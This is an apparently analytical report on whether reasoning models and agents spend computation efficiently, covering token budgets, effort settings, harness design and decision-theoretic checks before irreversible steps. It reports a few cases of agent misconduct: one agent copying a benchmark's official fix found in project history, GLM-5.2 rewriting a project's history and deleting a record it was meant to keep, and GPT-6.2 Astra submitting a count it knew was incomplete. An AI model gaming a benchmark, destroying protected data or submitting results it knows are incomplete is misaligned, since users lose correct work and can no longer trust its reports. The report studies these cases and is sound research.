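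If the effort setting represents how scarce computation is, a model whose token use doesn't change with it fails the most basic test of the directional forecast. But gpt-oss may be unusual, or these tasks may leave little computation to cut. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, used more than seven times as many tokens on Willison's pelican drawing task at max effort as at high.

Hu and Wang also report a result from earlier work by Yueqing Hu and others on how models acquire this sensitivity to difficulty. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times. Smaller models that learned by copying reasoning traces reached only 0.34, although their traces looked similar. Copying seems to transfer the style of long reasoning better than the judgement about when to use it.

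It is also unclear whether the written steps contribute to the answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a study in which removing half the steps from reasoning traces barely lowered performance. De Varda and colleagues accept that a trace may not faithfully record the computation behind an answer. The user pays for the trace either way, so if half of it is unnecessary, it matters whether the model could have identified that half beforehand.

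Wang proposes measuring the benefit of extra thinking directly by randomly assigning token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem and recording how the chance of a correct answer changes. This would produce the success curve that the earlier calculations of the best stopping point depend on. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, a worthwhile policy could include long runs that fail. If accuracy levelled off while traces kept growing, the extra tokens would be wasted.

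Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, ran a similar experiment on three small open-weight models. They set a minimum amount of thinking and inserted the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop sooner. The table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems that two of the models each solved.

| Thinking tokens | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
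|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 47% | 33% |
| 6,000 | 63% | 40% |
| 12,000 | 67% | 47% |
| 20,000 | 73% | 47% |
| 24,000 | 67% | 40% |

The first 2,000 tokens raised accuracy more than all the later tokens combined. With only 30 problems, each one counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the ups and downs beyond 12,000 tokens may be chance. Even so, both curves flatten, and a user who pays any appreciable amount for tokens would stop well before the end. The experiment shows where it would be sensible to stop, but not where these models would have stopped on their own, because the procedure controlled when they stopped.

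It also shows that the best use of further tokens may be a fresh attempt. With the same 24,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 80% of the problems when it made three shorter attempts and then combined them into one answer. On the 2025 competition, that approach scored 73%, compared with 60% for a single long trace. The DeepSeek model did no better with this approach. An agent working on the double-charge bug might do better by starting again from the logs than by extending a line of reasoning that isn't making progress.

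### Token use against a theoretical minimum

For a few problems, theory gives a standard that doesn't depend on people. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) studied how the minimum number of reasoning tokens grows with input size for three problems. The first, majority, is to decide whether a string of n zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros. The second is to decide whether any two numbers in a list, added to the list's last number, make a multiple of some fixed number. The third is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network.

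Their proofs use a simplified model of a transformer, the type of neural network behind these systems, in which each new token can draw on only a limited amount of information about the input. If the trace is too short, Tomlinson and colleagues can construct two inputs that have opposite answers but supply the network with identical information at every step. The network then produces the same trace and answer for both, so it gets one wrong. For all three problems, the minimum number of tokens grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. A model that reasons for the same length on every input must therefore fail once the input is large enough.

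Researchers tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on inputs of up to 101 items, with 500 examples of each size. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning, it was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input, as the theory requires. On problems that the theory classes as easy, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models were nearly perfect without reasoning, and with reasoning they didn't write more as the lists grew. This is good evidence for the directional forecast, and it comes from a stronger model than those in the human comparisons.

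The token counts are less impressive. Gemini 2.5 Pro used between 8,000 and 9,000 tokens on the largest inputs for majority and for the number-matching problem, which is more than 80 tokens per item, and still got about a quarter of the large inputs for majority wrong. GPT-5.2 used fewer tokens, but Tomlinson and colleagues found signs that it also used more than it needed. When they switched off its hidden reasoning and asked it to reason in exactly 200 words in the visible answer, its accuracy was nearly perfect on the largest matching and network problems. Limits of 50 and 100 words were too tight.

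The 200-word limit didn't work for the majority problem. GPT-5.2 often refused to count the ones step by step or jumped to a wrong total, although it solved the problem reliably with hidden reasoning. A harness rule that replaced hidden reasoning with this limit on every task would therefore save tokens on some tasks but produce wrong answers on others.

A model whose token use grows in proportion to problem size can still write several times as many tokens as it needs, and asymptotic bounded optimality allows this too. GPT-5.2 was also nearly perfect on these problems at every level of reasoning effort from low to high, so any extra tokens at the higher levels added almost no accuracy.

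### Early findings and newer models

The first studies of reasoning models found much cruder waste. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024) counted how many times a model solved the same problem within one response. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, solved the problem two to four times in roughly three quarters or more of its responses, and 13 times in one. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was around 60%. The models repeated solutions more on the easier sets of problems, the opposite of what bounded optimality predicts unless a check is more valuable on easy problems than on hard ones.

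The same two models had a different fault on difficult mathematics problems. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that they often dropped a promising approach and started another, and did so more in wrong answers than in right ones. The responses in which they switched were longer but no more accurate. The models chose poorly what to think about, and a cap on total tokens wouldn't correct that.

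R1 could also use more computation on a task than on a harder task that contained it. The Decoder reports an experiment in which R1 used far more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and then square the sum, and was less accurate on the simpler task. Human response times don't help detect this fault, but the comparison is easy to repeat with any new model.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, drew more attention. They gave reasoning models and ordinary models puzzles of increasing size, such as moving a stack of disks between pegs. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better with fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they used fewer reasoning tokens even though the puzzles were getting harder. Many readers took this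 as evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

The fall in effort does not by itself count against the forecast, since a bounded-optimal agent abandons hopeless tasks early. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the tests did not separate reasoning ability from limits on output, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. Moving 15 disks takes at least 32,767 moves, so a model that has to list them all may run out of room even if it knows the method. According to the comment's acknowledgments, Claude Opus did most of the writing, but the arithmetic is easy to check. A model that stops early because the full list won't fit is behaving sensibly, though a better one would report the problem at the start.

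Gema and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy on some tasks fell as models reasoned for longer. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a later study by Feng and colleagues (2026), which found that longer traces correlated with lower accuracy in mathematics and science. Such a correlation doesn't show that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because a hard problem can both lengthen the trace and cause the error. Only experiments that vary the length of reasoning on the same problem can distinguish these explanations.

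*OptimalThinkingBench* (August 2025) scores both faults together. It combines a test of easy questions, where thinking tokens count against a model, with a test of hard ones, where only accuracy counts. The combined score is low if either part is low. Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking switched off answered 97.4% of the easy questions correctly but only 32.1% of the hard ones, for a combined score of 48.3. Reasoning could have raised its accuracy on the easy questions by at most 2.6 percentage points, so a long trace there would nearly always have been wasted.

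GPT-5.2 looks much better than the models in the early studies. It solved Tomlinson and colleagues' hard problems almost perfectly, without thinking longer on the easy ones. Progress has been uneven across developers, though. On the lottery problem in Chen and colleagues' price comparison, Gemini 3 Flash used about 25 times as many thinking tokens as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies hide the raw traces of their leading models, so outsiders can't repeat the analyses of repeated solutions and abandoned approaches on them. Outsiders can still count tokens where the company reports them, but Tomlinson and colleagues had to leave out the Claude models because Anthropic did not report reasoning tokens separately.

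## Evidence from shared budgets and long tasks

A model working on a single problem only has to choose when to stop. When several problems share one budget, it also has to choose which to skip, and on a long task it has to choose among many possible next steps. Several experiments from the second half of 2026 test these choices, some on models released that year.

### One budget for a whole exam

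In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems. Five were open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and two were preview versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model received all the questions, their point values and the total token budget before it started. It could work in any order, skip questions or come back to them. The team built 50 exams of each length and reused them with different orders and point values.

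The best strategy divides tokens so that one more would add equally to the score on every question attempted, and it abandons the rest. Fan and colleagues measured how models actually divided their tokens by splitting each reasoning trace at the question labels and counting the tokens after each label. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The models worked through the questions largely in printed order (0.68) and tended to use fewer tokens on later ones (−0.34). This negative correlation strengthened with the length of the exam, from −0.17 with five questions to −0.48 with twenty. Point values, which the team assigned at random, had little correlation with the number of tokens used (0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths).

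The zero correlation between point value and effort in the shortest exams is weak evidence, because a model with enough tokens for nearly every question should divide them by difficulty, whatever the points. The open-weight models made a substantial attempt at 80% of the questions in those exams but only 40% in the longest exams, where the choice of questions therefore mattered much more. If all twenty questions were equally hard and the budget covered eight, a model that chose the eight most valuable would show a correlation of about 0.85. Real questions differ in difficulty, which lowers the ideal correlation, but probably not close to the observed 0.11. Even that small correlation came from the open-weight models. For the two DeepSeek V4 models, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.00.

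Fan and colleagues also tested whether the models had chosen good questions to attempt. They had each model solve every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then ranked the questions by points earned per token, counting wrong answers as zero. In ten-question exams with the easiest questions first, the average overlap between the questions a model attempted and the same number of top-ranked questions was 0.59, the level expected by chance. The overlap with the earliest questions in the exam was 0.76. The models also used 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed when solving them separately.

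This ranking relies on how much computation each question would take, which nobody told the models in advance. A fair standard would allow for mistakes about difficulty but still count it as an error to ignore the points printed beside each question.

A simpler comparison gives each question an equal share of the tokens and poses it separately. With five questions, four of the seven models scored higher when they divided the budget themselves, and the average gain was 2.6 percentage points. With ten questions, the two methods scored about the same. With twenty, every model scored lower when it divided the budget itself, by 5.0 points on average. An equal split is a low standard because it ignores difficulty and value. But posing questions separately also avoids any confusion from putting twenty in one prompt. The team reports this comparison only for exams in which harder questions were worth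 more.

The models also had no running count of the tokens they had used, because each wrote its whole trace in response to a single prompt. A harness could supply that count. Without it, the models may have neglected later questions partly because they misjudged how much budget was left.

### Did the models ignore value completely?

One part of the data supports a more favorable view of the models than Fan and colleagues' conclusion. They put the hardest questions first and changed only the points. The correlation between Qwen3-32B's working order and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions were worth the most, 0.26 when all questions were worth the same, and −0.25 when hard questions were worth the least. The points therefore affected where it began, and the two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

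The DeepSeek V4 models, which scored highest overall, adapted less. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the least, they still mostly followed the printed order. They scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the same questions ran from easiest to hardest.

The team repeated the experiment with four of the models on questions about what a short computer program returns. The budget was 3,000 tokens, enough for about three typical questions. The models worked in almost exactly the printed order (0.99), and the effort they spent on a question was again nearly unrelated to its value. If every question took the same number of tokens and was worth a random 1 to 15 points, the first three of twenty would be worth 24 points on average and the best three about 42. A model could get most of those extra points just by reading the list of points and answering the most valuable questions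 first.

### Planning before starting

Fan and colleagues told the models that questions differed in difficulty and that they should plan their token use wisely. In the twenty-question exams, the open-weight models then attempted 54% of the questions instead of 40%. Across the three exam lengths, a hint that they could skip questions had about half the effect, and a hint about rechecking did nothing or slightly reduced the number attempted. But the planning instruction did not improve the models' choice of questions. They still worked in close to the printed order, and the correlation between a question's value and the effort it received fell from 0.16 to 0.08. The instruction made the models spread their tokens over more questions, which helps only if the additional questions are worth the tokens.

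Training may teach a model to ration its tokens even when an instruction doesn't. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on three-problem exams, and it learned to do this. But it had to answer the problems in a fixed order, so it never had to choose where to start.

TRIAGE (Nazi and Dipta, 2026) tests planning by itself. According to Fan and colleagues, the model commits to an allocation before it starts, and the test scores that plan. In the exams, the model can change its allocation as it works. A model might be good at only one of these skills. It might write a sensible plan and then get stuck on the first hard question, or start without a plan but leave that question at the right time. An agent has to be good at adjusting its allocation during a task, because the difficulty of a bug often becomes clear only after some work.

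Sun and colleagues tested a related judgement by showing models a task and asking them to choose in advance the lowest effort level that would still solve it. The models' choices had no consistent advantage over picking a level at random. On one set of software repairs, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K3 matched the success rate of random choice and cost 3.1% less.

### What a higher effort setting buys

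The same team measured what happens when the user chooses the effort level. They ran eight models, including three versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 AIME problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 command-line tasks and 44 software repairs. For each model, they took the tasks it solved at every effort level and compared what those tasks cost at each level.

On these tasks, the highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most of the reported increases were smaller. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose 2.5-fold on the command-line tasks between low and xhigh effort. On the repairs, it rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because the agent made 28.4 calls instead of 14.7 and reread a growing history on each call.

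A user who chooses high effort is asking for some increase in tokens, and in effect telling the model to apply a smaller penalty per token. In the earlier example of a task worth 10 points with difficulty 1,000, the best stopping point is 2,303 tokens at the original penalty. Cutting the penalty to a tenth only doubles that, to 4,605. No realistic cut would justify a 42-fold increase on such a curve. The model couldn't know in advance that low effort would succeed, but once it has a working answer, it should need less evidence on an easy task than on a hard one. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model adapts to difficulty.

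Agents also failed some tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh on the command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per level, so some results would have changed even at the same setting. If the two levels were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 58% of the time. The team also examined another benchmark, DeepSWE, with four runs of each task per level, and found losses at rates comparable to chance. These reversals are therefore poor evidence that more thinking makes an agent worse at particular tasks.

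Turning reasoning off can raise the cost of a task because the agent may take more steps. On tasks it solved at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. An agent that sends commands to the payment server without first working out what the double charge implies may likewise spend more on reading the output than it saves on reasoning.

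### More effort can mean a different method

Part of the apparent gain from effort on the software repairs came from copying. The benchmark's files included each project's history, which sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. One agent at xhigh wrote its own repair, found the official one, copied it over its own work and checked that the two files matched. That run cost $1.00, while the same model without reasoning fixed the bug from the description and the code for $0.19.

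Sun and colleagues then removed the project history and blocked most internet access. The table gives the percentage of the 44 repairs that four of the models each solved before and after this correction.

| Model | Original, low effort | Original, highest effort | Corrected, low effort | Corrected, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 77.3 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5 | 79.5 | 56.8 | 50.0 |
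| Kimi K3 | 65.9 | 93.2 | 54.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.1 | 84.1 | 54.5 | 72.7 |

Each repair counts for 2.3 percentage points, so small differences mean little. After the correction, the gains for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash shrank but remained, while those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 disappeared. Looking for an existing fix can be a good use of computation in real work, but a benchmark that rewards it overstates how much extra reasoning helps a model solve a bug by itself.

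Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, whether or not the checks affected the result. Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on command-line tasks it passed at both the lowest and highest effort, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both. The additional checks therefore went mainly to work that was already good enough. In another case, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort, but at maximum effort, despite checking more, it rewrote a project's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

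### Raising effort only after a failure

Sun and colleagues propose that the harness run each task at the lowest reasoning level and start again at the highest if an outside check rejects the result. This rule matched or beat always using the highest level, for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25% on AIME, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected repairs. On the command-line tasks, four models became cheaper to run and four became more expensive.

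The team reconstructed the rule from runs it already had, and the rule succeeds whenever either the low run or the high run did, so it could not score below the high run alone. Sun and colleagues made a fairer comparison with the DeepSWE results by giving every policy two attempts. Each cell shows the success rate and the average cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then xhigh | Xhigh, then xhigh |
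|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, raising the effort of the second attempt costs about $12 per additional success, and raising the first as well costs about $73 per additional success. With GPT-5.6 Luna, raising the first as well costs only 87 cents per additional success, because low effort almost never works. If a repair is worth $10, the best of the three policies is low effort on both attempts for Sol and xhigh from the start for Luna. If a repair is worth $50, the best policy for Sol is to start at low effort and raise it on the second attempt. A single rule for all models and tasks would waste money on some of them.

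Earlier, this report counted a simple addition to the harness as evidence against the forecast if it raised the average score after token costs. This rule counts as such evidence only where the agent could have run the same check. Sun and colleagues used the benchmark's own verdict, which the agent does not see. A developer whose tests reproduce the double charge can give the harness nearly the same information, but someone who commissions a market report usually can't.

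### Tokens an agent could do without

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the unnecessary parts of agents' runs, which can't be identified from the total bill. They studied agents built on six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on customer service, software repair and general tool-use tasks. A separate language model read each complete run and marked text that could be removed without losing useful work. It distinguished repeated information, repeated lookups and padding from detours, which are explorations that looked reasonable but produced nothing useful.

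About 18% of the output tokens were removable by this standard. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another produced in total to solve the same task.

To check these judgements, the team removed text and let the agent continue. They used Kimi K3 because it exposes its full reasoning. In the most demanding version, the judge deleted repetition and padding from each piece of reasoning during the run, and Kimi K3 then chose its next action again from what remained.

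| Deleted reasoning | Software repairs solved | Tool-use tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46%) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The judge therefore left most of the useful reasoning intact, with one clear exception in the first turn of the tool-use tasks. In a separate test, Zeng and colleagues deleted the marked text from only that turn, a median of 111 tokens, and success fell from 75.3% to 65.6%. Nine tasks changed from solved to unsolved and none changed the other way, which would happen by chance about once in 250 trials. Restating the request in the first turn may help a model plan even when it adds no information.

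Kimi K3 might not have been able to save 41% to 46% of its reasoning, because the sentences that remained may have depended on the text that was later deleted. For example, a model might copy out a line from the shop's log and then notice a problem with it. Deleting the copied line afterwards keeps the discovery, but a model trained never to copy lines might not notice the problem. The judge also uses computation. Only training or instructing the model to omit such text would show how much it can save.

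The comparison between models provides limited evidence. Waste varied much more among types of task than among the six models, and models with less waste were sometimes more successful. For every model except Kimi K3, the team could audit only visible replies and tool calls. Its figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 therefore leave out hidden reasoning, where overthinking would be most likely to show.

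Zeng and colleagues also varied Kimi K3's reasoning effort. Like Sun and colleagues, they found that a little reasoning can save more tokens than it uses. Raising effort from none to low slightly improved results and cut token use by 1.48 million across the tasks. Going from low to high added 0.99 million tokens and raised success from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to max added another 0.80 million without a measurable gain, and 81% of those tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change.

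Yet the judge did not mark most of this extra reasoning as wasteful. On tasks solved at both high and max, the removable share rose only from 23.7% to 24.9%, while the cost rose by 62%. An agent can take a longer route in which every step looks useful, so counting removable sentences misses much of what a bounded-optimal agent would save.

### Tasks where effort pays

On some tasks, higher effort keeps improving the result. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company in New York with 81 million orders and gives agents 210 jobs in its database, such as banning fraudulent accounts or forecasting courier pay. The simulation contains the company's true state, so the benchmark can score each decision by its consequences.

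Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 59.5 out of 100 at extra-high effort. Compared with low effort, medium added 17.0 points to its score, high added a further 5.9, and the step up to extra-high added only 4.0. These are the diminishing returns assumed in the earlier examples. Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, still gained 11.5 points at the last step. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped improving detectably after medium, and Muse Spark 1.3 changed by less than 2 points. Each setting had only one run per task, but the larger gains are well beyond the margins of error. Whether Opus's last 4.0 points are worth the extra money depends on the value of the decision. In one task, a company is about to cut $9.6 million from courier bonuses, and a few more dollars of reasoning would be trivial by comparison.

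These agents sometimes thought too little. One task asked how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The app sent a report every half hour when a courier was idle, but the database kept only one per hour. GPT-6 Astra noticed the gap, wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, and submitted the count anyway. Across all the models, only one of 47 completed runs added the missing reports, and it was by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at extra-high effort. A run could last 500 turns, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 23 per task, so it could have kept working.

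Overconfidence could cause such early stopping, because an agent that is too sure of its forecast will also underestimate how much it could learn from another query. The agents' 80% forecast ranges contained the true value only 44.8% of the time. In the bonus task, more computation of the same kind would not have helped GPT-6 Astra, which built an elaborate statistical model but optimized the wrong objective. Its plan lost $86,281, whereas an equal cut everywhere would have saved about $400,000.

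Extra reasoning may not help when the situation changes while an agent thinks. In *LOLPlay*, Yu (2026) had agents play *League of Legends*, an online battle game that kept running while they reasoned. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. Its average response took 7.5 seconds at low effort and 16.7 at high, so at high effort it got fewer turns and often acted on a scene that had already changed. High effort did not beat low effort for either of the other two models tested. The scores in each comparison differ by three tasks or fewer, so none is strong evidence that high effort hurts, but it is fairly clear that the models did not play better with more deliberation. The user had set the effort level, but a model that weighed the delay would still have kept its reasoning short.

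### A controller that chooses the next computation

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a harness that makes choosing the next computation a separate job. Workers, either single model calls or coding agents, attempt the task. A controller, run by the same language model, directs them in a four-stage cycle. It updates a short summary of the findings so far, proposes several next steps, compares their likely value with the remaining budget, and sends the chosen work to one or more workers with the relevant earlier results. On the double-charge bug, it might choose between checking the payment company's log, testing a promising patch and starting over.

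The comparison system used the same workers but chose each step in a single call that included the whole history. The team tested both systems on proofs, abstract puzzles, long chains of reasoning and reconstructing computer programs, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The separate controller scored higher in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain per benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points, and individual gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 points.

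The controller also judged the work better than the workers did. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs, the workers' confidence ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 55% of the time, close to chance, while the controller's verdict did so 88% of the time. A model can thus have information about its progress that it doesn't use when the same call has to both do the work and judge it.

The result is less conclusive as a test of efficient thinking. Both systems had the same maximum number of calls, but calls differ in length, and the simpler system often stopped early. When reconstructing programs with GPT-5.5, the simpler system used about 18% of its 1,200 calls and scored 63.7%, while the controller used roughly five times as many and scored 71.5%. A user who pays for every call might reasonably prefer the simpler system. But raising the simpler system's call limit did not improve its score,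 so the controller at least made productive use of calls that the simpler system left unused.

The controller's benefit also has to outweigh the calls it uses. With Claude Opus 4.8 and a limit of 400, it scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for the simpler system, and it scored higher only at larger limits. The theory predicts this pattern, because explicitly estimating the value of computation is worthwhile only when there is enough later work for the estimate to improve. The design changed the memory and the summary as well as the decision process, so the experiment can't show which change produced the gain.

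### Whether newer models do better

The evidence on successive models is mixed. In the exams, the DeepSeek V4 models solved problems better than the others but were no better at rationing tokens. In the longest exams, they attempted only 23% and 29% of the questions, a smaller share than the older open-weight models did on average. Fan and colleagues tested no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the leading models of late 2026 might do much better.

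Argo-Bench allows two comparisons between a model and its successor, each at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Average score | Calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 36.8 | 38 | $0.85 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.5 | 24 | $0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.3 | 55 | $2.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.8 | 77 | $3.74 |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than its predecessor, made fewer calls and cost less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost 80% more than its predecessor and tripled the score. Both newer models score more per dollar, so the total lost to poor reasoning may well be falling, though the newer models may simply know more about databases. Researchers could separate better knowledge from better budgeting by repeating the exams with each new generation and adjusting the budgets so that each model could solve the same share of the questions.

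### The model or the model with its harness

Much of the waste comes from the combination of a model and its harness. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in several harnesses at the same effort setting, and it produced more than four times as much reasoning in one as in another on the same tasks. Three of the harnesses started software repairs in the wrong Python environment, which caused errors and repeated attempts to recover. Kimi K3 also repeatedly wrote out what it remembered of a project's official fix and later abandoned it. This happened at nearly the same rate in every harness but hardly ever on the tool-use tasks, so it probably came from the model and the type of task.

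A faulty Python environment counts against the forecast only if the harness is treated as part of the program. Under that definition, the forecast can also come true more easily, because engineers can fix a harness without waiting for a new model. For example, Dahal and colleagues did not train either of their controllers, and Sun and colleagues' escalation rule needs only a check and a second run.

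A forecast about the whole system depends on engineers noticing the waste and on someone choosing the right rule for each model, budget and type of task. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access during software repairs, agents kept trying to install packages and reach unavailable sites. Their output grew, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated each new attempt as reasonable. A harness that detected the missing connection could report it to the model, or end the run when no progress was possible.

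## What each outcome means for predicting agents from decision theory

To use ordinary decision theory to predict what an agent will do, an observer needs to know the agent's options, how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, and how much it values each one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires or values completely determine its choices, though some philosophers dispute this. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* represents beliefs by a function that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and desires by a utility function. The basic model does not include the computation that leads from these to a choice.

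To predict an agent from bounded optimality, the observer must also know the machine, the task distribution and how heavily computation is penalized. The observer then predicts what the program with the best average score would do in a given case, which may not be the best act in that case.

### A check before an irreversible step

Suppose the agent has fixed the double charge and is about to permanently delete the duplicate payment records. In this invented example, there is a 2% chance that its list includes genuine payments, and deleting them would cost the shop $500. A $3 check would catch 90% of such errors. Checking would prevent an average loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × $500 = $9, so the agent should check. If the possible loss were $100, checking would prevent an average loss of only $1.80, so the agent should delete the records without checking. Checking is worthwhile when the possible loss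 is more than about $167.

An observer who knows these numbers, and knows that the agent acts on them, can predict both choices without knowing how the agent was made. Knowing the numbers doesn't help predict the behavior of an agent that has simply learned to verify its work at high effort and not at low effort.

| Agent | Possible loss of $100 | Possible loss of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows decision theory | Deletes at once | Checks |
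| Follows habit, low effort | Deletes at once | Deletes at once |
| Follows habit, high effort | Checks | Checks |

At either effort level, the habitual agent does the right thing in one of the two cases, so a single observation is weak evidence of how an agent decides. An experimenter has to change the possible loss while keeping the effort setting fixed. The closest published evidence comes from exams in which point values had almost no relation to the number of tokens a model used, and those results look more like habit.

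Rival versions of decision theory seldom disagree about a case like this. *Coherent Care* notes that evidential decision theory needs only probabilities and utilities, while causal decision theory also needs an account of what each act would cause. Both theories recommend the check even if the agent checks mainly when its list looks suspicious. Errors would then be more common in the lists it checks, and someone who knew only about that correlation might take checking as a sign of an error. But the agent has already seen the list, so its decision to check gives it no further evidence of one.

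### Where the numbers come from

LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality* lists a 2020 post by Abram Demski titled *What does it mean to apply decision theory?* That question is hard for a limited agent because the agent isn't given the 2%, the 90% or the $500. It has to estimate them by reading the list and looking up how the shop uses its records, which could easily take more computation than the $3 check. Estimating first whether the estimate is worth making would also take computation.

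David Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* tries to solve this regress together with a second problem, which is that it sometimes seems rational for a bounded agent to act irrationally on the basis of rational deliberation. One strategy he reviews weakens the norms of rationality until limited agents can satisfy them. Bounded optimality instead applies a demanding norm to whole programs.

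Saying that a limited agent will use whatever rules of thumb perform well doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. Jesse Clifton and a coauthor, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, say they can't find a meaning of "good performance" that respects an agent's final goals and gives much guidance on its own. One meaning they consider is that the agent's accuracy or utility converges quickly enough to a good value. An agent could meet that condition over a million tasks and still delete today's records without checking them first. Bounded optimality is more definite, but a forecaster has no frequencies to average over for the first deletion on a new payment system, and has to supply them by judgement.

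### When the best program skips the check

Suppose now that one step in 10,000 has $500 at stake and the others put nothing at risk. To find the dangerous steps, the agent would have to spend $0.01 on every step working out whether it is irreversible. Checking a dangerous step would gain it $6, which is the $9 of prevented losses minus the $3 check. That averages $0.0006 per step, far less than the $0.01 it spends looking.

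If the agent has no cheaper way to recognize the danger, the best program therefore doesn't look for it. Over a million steps, that program meets 100 dangerous ones, gets two wrong and loses $1,000. Looking for danger would cost $10,000, plus $300 for checks, and would prevent only $900 of that loss. It would become worthwhile if more than one step in 600 were dangerous, or if each mistake cost more than about $5,700.

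So an observer who knows only that $500 is at stake will predict that the agent checks before deleting the records, but a bounded-optimal agent will delete them without checking. This is another case where the best program fails on a single task, and here the observer can calculate when it will happen.

A bounded-optimal agent should check before obvious deletions but overlook some that are harder to recognize. At $40 per million output tokens, one cent buys 250 tokens of reasoning, while the average gain from looking for danger would pay for only 15. But a language model may need no extra tokens to recognize that a command to delete a database is dangerous, since it has to process the command anyway. A setting that makes the payment company purge its records after thirty days is much easier to miss.

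At low effort, this agent and a habitual one both skip the check, but the user can tell them apart by stating in the instructions that the next step is permanent and puts $500 at risk. Recognizing the danger then takes almost no computation, so the bounded-optimal agent should check, provided its training covered such warnings. The habitual agent will still delete without checking if its low-effort habit ignores the stakes.

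### Predictions if agents come close

If agents come close to bounded optimality, an observer can predict how they will respond to a change in the price of computation. For example, if an agent has a 2% chance of error and a check catches 90% of errors, checking is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds the price of the check divided by 0.018. If the check costs $6, the agent should run it only when the possible loss is above $333, and if the price falls to 30 cents, that threshold falls to $17.

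Cheaper tokens should also make agents look for hidden dangers. In the example, looking for the one dangerous step in 10,000 becomes worthwhile once the token price has fallen by a factor of about 11.4. That would take about 13 months at the tenfold yearly fall that Cottier estimated for a fixed level of ability. But an agent trained at the old price can be expected to change its behaviour only if someone retrains it, or if someone tells it the new price and it has learned to respond to such information.

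The remaining errors should be systematic, clustering in situations that were rare in training and hard to recognize, and every copy of the model will share them. An attacker can exploit them by disguising a dangerous step as a routine one. Systematic errors are also easier to fix. A harness can scan each command for known ways of deleting data and require confirmation when it finds one. Ordinary software does this for a tiny fraction of a cent per step.

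Even if the forecast is true, the observer can't infer that the agent will calculate the value of running a check, or that an agent with a good record on software repairs will do well at buying office supplies.

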